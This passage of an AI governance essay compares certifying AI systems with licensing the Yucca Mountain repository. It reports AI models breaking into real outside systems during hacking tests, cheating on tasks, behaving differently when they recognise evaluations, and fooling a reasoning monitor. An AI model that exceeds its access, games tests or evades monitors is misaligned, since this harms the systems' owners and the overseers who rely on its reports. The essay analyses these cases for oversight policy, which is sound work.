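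Nine experts could not fill in thousands of values, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the values for the other eight kinds of attack while playing five security specialists. They compared the model with the human experts on the ransomware attack. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

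In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the expected damage fell, partly because the AI estimator predicted that such tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the estimator also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, which lowers the mean, so the method probably caused some of the fall.

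Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope publishing the figures will let other experts say exactly where they disagree.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that defenders don't change their behavior. If attacks became more profitable, more gangs would join in, and companies would spend more on security. Governments might also step in if losses grew large enough. These reactions could change the total more than any single step in the table. The model also leaves out completely new kinds of attack, and the modelers think it may handle rare, very costly attacks badly.

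An alternative is to describe an AI system to the experts in full and ask them directly how much damage they expect. They could then allow for reactions that the formula leaves out. But people find narrow questions easier to answer, and experts asked for a total may each imagine a different scenario. Defenders can also use a detailed model to see which step is worth blocking.

However, if experts agree about every step but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The organisers chose that structure, and no range in the table reflects doubts about it. DOE had the same problem when it sampled 392 inputs within one version of its model. The obvious remedy is to ask experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total, and to investigate when the two results differ.

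### Belief and plausibility

Researchers regularly ask experts for the probability that AI will cause the extinction or near-extinction of humanity, although there are no past cases to count, as there are for cyberattacks. In one study, a group of sceptics put it at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts at 25%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is the wrong way to express such views because it hides how little anyone knows.

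Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you have to estimate how likely the next roll is to show a star.

- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star supports a *belief* of 1/6.
- You know that two sides are blank, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable guess at the *probability* is 1/3.

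Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, which the missing evidence would close.

Lohn suggests that experts state three numbers adding up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean either of these:

| | Will happen | Won't happen | Ignorance | Plausibility |
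|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uninformed expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

In both rows, a quarter of the expert's evidence points to a catastrophe, so both experts give a probability of 25%. But the first expert knows a lot and considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second knows almost nothing and can't rule it out. More research would help the second expert much more than the first. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

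The questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would show how much of the dispute is about evidence. They would also have been useful at Yucca Mountain, where DOE combined chance and ignorance in a single mean dose. But the three numbers are still personal judgments, and a regulator couldn't decide what to do from them alone. If the limit on the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the uninformed expert's belief would be below it and the plausibility would be about a hundred times the limit. A developer would want the regulator to use belief, and a worried member of the public would want plausibility. Choosing between them means deciding who has the burden of proof. If a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as in a safety case, the regulator should use plausibility, and hardly any claim about catastrophe would pass at present.

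Lohn accepts that ordinary probability often suits cyberattacks, which supports Murray and colleagues' choice of subject. This gives less support for extending their method to events with no history.

### What developers have to do

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for "high-risk" systems have not started. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid, as well as AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Companies will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, let people oversee the system and monitor it after sale. An amendment delayed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

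These duties mainly concern processes and documents. The Act does require the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own compliance. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for these models calls on signatories to model the most serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but it's one way for a company to show that it meets the binding duties.

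US President Trump and technology executives signed an accord on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Though the accord is voluntary, Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says that it leaves room for later legislation.

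On 3 December, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines, which apply to SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce by then how it will introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

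| | Legal force | Outcome | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Acceptable remaining risk, with no figure | Risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale | Technical documentation |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | No common numerical limit | Modelling of the most serious risks | Safety framework and a report on each model |
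| White House accord | Voluntary | No unintended access to other systems, with no figure | Internal team, outside auditor, board review | Plan and timetable for controls |

By comparison, a safety case is a document whose author has to show that the risk itself is low enough. None of the three arrangements in the table sets a common figure for how low that is. An auditor under the accord can check whether a company follows its own standards, but has no equivalent of the 100 mrem limit to compare the result with.

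### Procedures while the science is weak

There is a good argument for relying on procedures for now. If a government capped the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, nobody could check whether a developer complied. Developers would probably respond with risk models full of guesses, and the precise totals could make officials overconfident. Governments can already enforce a duty to run tests, keep records, admit auditors and report accidents. This duty also produces the evidence that regulators would need to set a sensible limit later, and they can replace a useless test without revisiting how much risk is acceptable.

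A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Procedures also let governments put off deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is mostly a political question that better tests won't settle.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system that would eventually combine the two approaches. Regulators would require developers to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying an AI model for release. The ransomware study suggests that this won't be possible soon. If human experts' and an AI estimator's estimates for a familiar crime can differ more than tenfold, a regulator could rarely be sure whether a new system was within a limit. Touzet and colleagues also want more research into AI systems that developers can mathematically prove safe, because other industries don't rely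 on probabilities alone for their worst hazards.

Some outcomes don't require a forecast. For example, an auditor with access to the records can often tell whether a company's AI agent broke into someone else's computers last month. The accord already treats such break-ins as something to prevent. Governments could penalise them now, without first learning how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

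## Where the comparison between a repository and an AI system holds and where it fails

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology, but they usually have bombs or reactors in mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorts them into four problem areas:

- how scientists and governments handled a powerful technology in its first years;
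- rivalry between states, including deterrence;
- international bodies and treaties;
- safety regulation within one country.

None of the 43 appears to concern waste disposal, and no author seems to have compared certifying an AI system with licensing a repository. The closest links are slight. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2004 Nuclear Energy Agency report from the waste field on uncertainty in safety cases. Oreskes and her co-authors remarked in 1994 that their doubts about earth-science models probably applied to AI models too. The comparison with Yucca Mountain therefore still needs to be tested, since no body of scholarship supports it.

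Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. Many of the differences they describe concern how weapons spread. For example, governments can fairly easily notice reactors and centrifuges crossing a border, but not a copied file. This is a serious problem for a treaty, but it matters less to whether a developer can show that a particular system is safe.

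Hatz replies to such critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields differ, because it can show what won't work. By that standard, Yucca Mountain could be worth studying even if few of its rules suit AI.

### What the two tasks share

DOE and an AI developer both have to vouch for behaviour that nobody can yet observe, and both fill the gap with models and expert judgment. DOE had its panel on volcanoes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew on 25 expert interviews for its forecast of how well people will be able to oversee AI, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

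The applicant also writes most of the analysis. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, the company took a harsher view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote.

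Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the record even though doing so made it look worse. But until September, outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's own first reading. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for an independent investigation with wide access to staff and records. The NRC's power to question DOE came from law, whereas METR's access comes from a contract that runs for eight weeks unless both sides extend it.

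The comparison is weakest on legal duty, because most duties on AI developers are voluntary or not yet in force. Yucca Mountain is a better guide to what might happen if governments made AI developers prove their systems were safe than to what developers have to do now.

### Testing a model can change its behaviour

Tests at Yucca Mountain disturbed the rock. Boreholes altered how water moved, and ventilation dried the tunnels. But the rock couldn't recognise a test and behave more safely while it lasted, as an AI system might.

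AI models can pick up signs that they are being tested, and this sometimes changes their behaviour. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When AISI tested two of Anthropic's models, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that they were behaving differently because they recognised an evaluation.

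One small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested a single task, and calls the work very tentative.

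Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In these long tasks, the model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

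Anthropic warns that tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. It expects that more capable models may recognise tests and behave better in them. But when it recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where their written reasoning treated part of the setting as fake. The models were right, so the result may overstate how harmfully they would act in a setting they believed was real. A developer can't correct for an error by adding a safety margin without knowing the error's direction.

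Test awareness also limits how much a developer can learn by repeating tests. Suppose that a safe model passes every test and a dangerous one fails each test with a 10% chance. The dangerous model would pass 50 tests in a row with a probability of

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%,

so 50 passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by almost 200. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the dangerous model would recognise the whole set of tests and behave well throughout. Then 50 passes only double the odds, and another thousand passes would hardly add anything. In general, if the chance of such recognition is r, no number of passes can multiply the odds by more than 1/r.

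Nobody knows r for any current model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a pseudonymous post by cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers used tools that inspect a model's internal workings and concluded that in 43% of the audit records, awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36%. In the post, cheema criticizes the report for giving little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the 43% is a minor flaw in the audit or a reason to disregard the audit.

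Developers have other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and use, simulated deployments, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where its methods fall short. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down while it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

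The most serious obstacle to copying the repository model is that an AI system may behave differently because it is being tested. DOE's tests of Alloy 22 were far too short, but nobody had to consider whether the metal corroded more slowly because it was being tested.

### Feedback arrives sooner, but not for everything

An AI developer can learn within days how a model behaves in ordinary use, while DOE would have had to wait thousands of years for the first dose. Suppose that a system fails independently in each use with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

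(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures this would allow in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

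Nobody can compile such a table for a repository, because not even one has operated for 10,000 years. A popular AI model can be used a million times in a day, so its developer can soon have better statistics on common tasks than DOE could ever have collected on repositories.

But the bound holds only if future use resembles the trials. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind the trials never included. A million trials without a failure would provide no evidence about that 1%. If the system failed every time in such use, its overall failure rate would be about 1%, more than 3,000 times the bound in the table.

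This is roughly what happened to Anthropic. It had tested its models on many hacking exercises, but never on one that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is "an open research problem."

Even a correct count of incidents can give a misleading rate. The company first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs that had got into outside systems, or about 1 in 23,500. It later searched some 481 million records of many kinds and knew of seven such runs, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many records in which such an incident was unlikely. Neither rate applies to next year's customers, who will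 give the models different tasks.

The condition is easier to meet when an AI system has a narrower use. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) sketches a safety case for a robot with AI on a nuclear site. It reports that the British nuclear industry considers AI too immature to fit easily with its cautious methods, but argues that a safety case is possible with good engineering. The robot's surroundings, as the paper points out, are generally well constrained, whereas a general-purpose chatbot's are not.

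Feedback also depends on someone noticing the failure. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. Some failures are also too serious to learn from afterwards. Developers can use feedback to reduce small, frequent errors, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, they are in much the same position as DOE and have to rely on argument because they have no record to draw on.

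### An AI system can change after approval

After about a century of monitoring, Yucca Mountain would have become what Geoscientist's *Nuclear challenges* calls a "sealed-and-forget" repository. If people discovered a mistake in the year 5000, they would have had to excavate the repository to fix it.

AI companies can retrain, restrict or switch off a faulty model, and they can stop developing a model before it is finished. In August 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, relayed a reporter's account that OpenAI had paused training its Astra model for two weeks, and kept a larger training run on hold, after its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

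This advantage is probably the best reason to accept weaker evidence for an AI system than for a repository. But each change makes the earlier evidence less relevant, which was not a problem with the mountain, and a change can also make a model worse. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't properly complete a task. The company doubted the quality of these exercises, and its staff found the version trained without them more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, so the company chose it. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

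A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can then prevent the models from spreading. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards cheaply with some further training. Releasing such a model is like closing a repository, except that thousands of strangers can then alter what the developer tested. A regulator who accepts weaker evidence because a company can withdraw its model should not accept it for a model that anyone can download.

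### What the science can support

DOE could use undisputed physical laws to put a ceiling on the harm from a repository. Radioactive decay follows a known formula and matter is conserved, so a repository can never release more of a nuclide than the waste contains or produces by decay. Nothing comparable limits what an AI system might do. Its effects depend on what people connect it to, and its abilities may be greater than testers found.

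But the geology is less mature than it can seem. In 1984, hydrologists had the right laws but estimated the water flow at a tenth of their later figure because they were wrong about the water's path. A post on the Cambridge Blog lists "unrealistic demands for earth-science predictions" among the reasons nuclear waste has been so hard to deal with.

Even so, the Yucca Mountain researchers could usually say what kind of mistake they had made. They could drill, find the water in the cracks and correct their model of the site. When Anthropic investigated why its AI models explained away inconvenient evidence, it had all the training records and could rerun parts of the training. It found that adding more exercises on accepting failure reduced the behaviour, but it could not identify a single root cause. Developers can often change a behaviour without knowing what caused it, which makes it hard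 to predict what else the change will affect.

An AI developer needs less theory than DOE did, because it doesn't have to extrapolate from five years to a million. If a company replaces a model within a year and records its use throughout, a rough understanding of the model may be enough for ordinary risks. It isn't enough for behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, just as five years of tank tests could not rule out that a protective film would fail after 20,000 years.

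### The case against borrowing from safety engineering

Some AI safety researchers reject the whole approach. They argue that safety engineering developed for machines with many parts that engineers understand, where the difficulty is managing how the parts interact. In their view, an AI system is instead a fairly simple arrangement around one component that nobody understands. The danger may also come from an opponent looking for the weakest point, whether a person misusing the model or the model itself. They think a better comparison is how a bank protects itself against dishonest employees.

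Yucca Mountain supports this objection. The rules asked DOE to consider accidental drilling, but not anyone who was trying to release the waste.

The usual defence in safety engineering is to have several barriers, and an opponent can defeat that too. If three safeguards each miss 1% of failures, and they miss them independently, all three miss only one failure in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

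If one trick gets past all three, the calculation is worthless. Anthropic found a small example when it checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which read the model's written reasoning, would probably have missed the most serious case. The model kept writing that the setting was simulated, and the monitor treated this as a sign that the actions were permitted, so the same fault affected both. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged far more of the same actions.

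The critics are right that a developer should not treat a model's failures as random, like defects in a batch of packages. But their objection is to one kind of evidence, and it doesn't rule out a structured argument. A bank can show an auditor that no cashier can empty the vault alone, even if it can't prove that its cashiers are honest. Similarly, a developer could assume that the model will try to cause harm and argue that it would fail. Such an argument needs testers who try hard to defeat the safeguards, and it gets harder to make as models become more capable.

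Critics also worry that requiring a company to show that its system is safe gives the regulator so much discretion that the company or a minister could press it to accept a poor argument. A list of required safeguards leaves less room for such pressure. That risk is real, but a list also gives the regulator little basis for objecting when a company has done everything on it and the system is still dangerous.

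### Which rules would carry over

Of the works Hatz reviews, those on domestic safety regulation are the most optimistic about borrowing. Several recommend that developers show that risks stay below preset thresholds, and that oversight continue throughout a system's life. Hatz does not discuss the regulatory tools that American regulators invented for Yucca Mountain, some of which would transfer to AI much better than others.

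The looser dose limit for later years would not carry over to AI. The EPA loosened the limit because uncertainty grows over time, but a regulator of AI can avoid that growth by letting an approval expire. Records of use also accumulate, so uncertainty about a model should shrink as long as neither the model nor its use changes much. It would make more sense to start with strict limits on users and permissions, then relax them as evidence comes in.

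Fixed assumptions, such as the EPA's single borehole, are more promising. A regulator could define a hypothetical criminal with a stated level of skill, budget and number of attempts, and require every developer to show how much its model would help that person. The results would be comparable, and no company could make its model look safer by assuming a less skilled criminal.

But developers can train a model to pass a test they know about, and the model may recognise the test, whereas the rock at Yucca Mountain can't adapt to the borehole scenario. The AI regulator should therefore publish its assumptions but keep the test questions secret and replace the questions often. It should also update the assumptions, as WIPP's regulator did when drilling increased. Next year's criminals and defences are partly visible already, unlike society in the distant future.

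AI developers can't offer proof any more than DOE could, so a softer standard like the "reasonable expectation" that applied to DOE is tempting. Unlike DOE, though, they can often get better evidence by testing for another three months or releasing the model to fewer people. A standard for AI should take account of the evidence that a developer could have collected and didn't. Under the EPA's definition, an analyst must not leave out an important factor because it is hard to quantify, and that rule would transfer well to AI. Test awareness is such a factor, so a developer that reported how common it was would also have to address its effect.

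The EPA lost its 10,000-year limit because the law tied its rules to the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. A similar tie could stop an AI regulator from ignoring inconvenient science, but AI changes much faster than the geology of Yucca Mountain. The Academy's committee reported in 1995, and the geology had hardly changed by 2008, when the EPA was still writing rules to match. AISI published its forecast about oversight in May 2026, and by December Taylor and colleagues were reporting that parts of it had come true early. If a law bound an AI regulator to a single report, the advice would soon be out of date. A standing panel would be better, with the regulator required to follow each new finding or explain publicly why it had not. Experts also disagree more about AI than they did about the mountain, so the panel would need narrow questions, such as whether a given type of test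 still works.

Recertification is the part of the comparison that fits AI best, but WIPP's five-year interval would be far too long. A developer should have to renew its case when it retrains the model, gives it access to new tools, opens it to a new kind of user or has a serious incident, rather than on a fixed schedule. A refusal to recertify would also be more credible than at a repository, because a company needs only an afternoon to switch off a model that it runs itself, whereas emptying a half-filled repository would take years.

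The hard part is deciding which changes should require a full review. If every small update required one, companies would delay repairs or relabel them. A regulator could have the developer rerun a hidden set of tests after each change, and begin a full review only if the results changed more than they usually vary. With Claude Mythos 5, the results stayed within that range, so the rule would probably not have required a full review.
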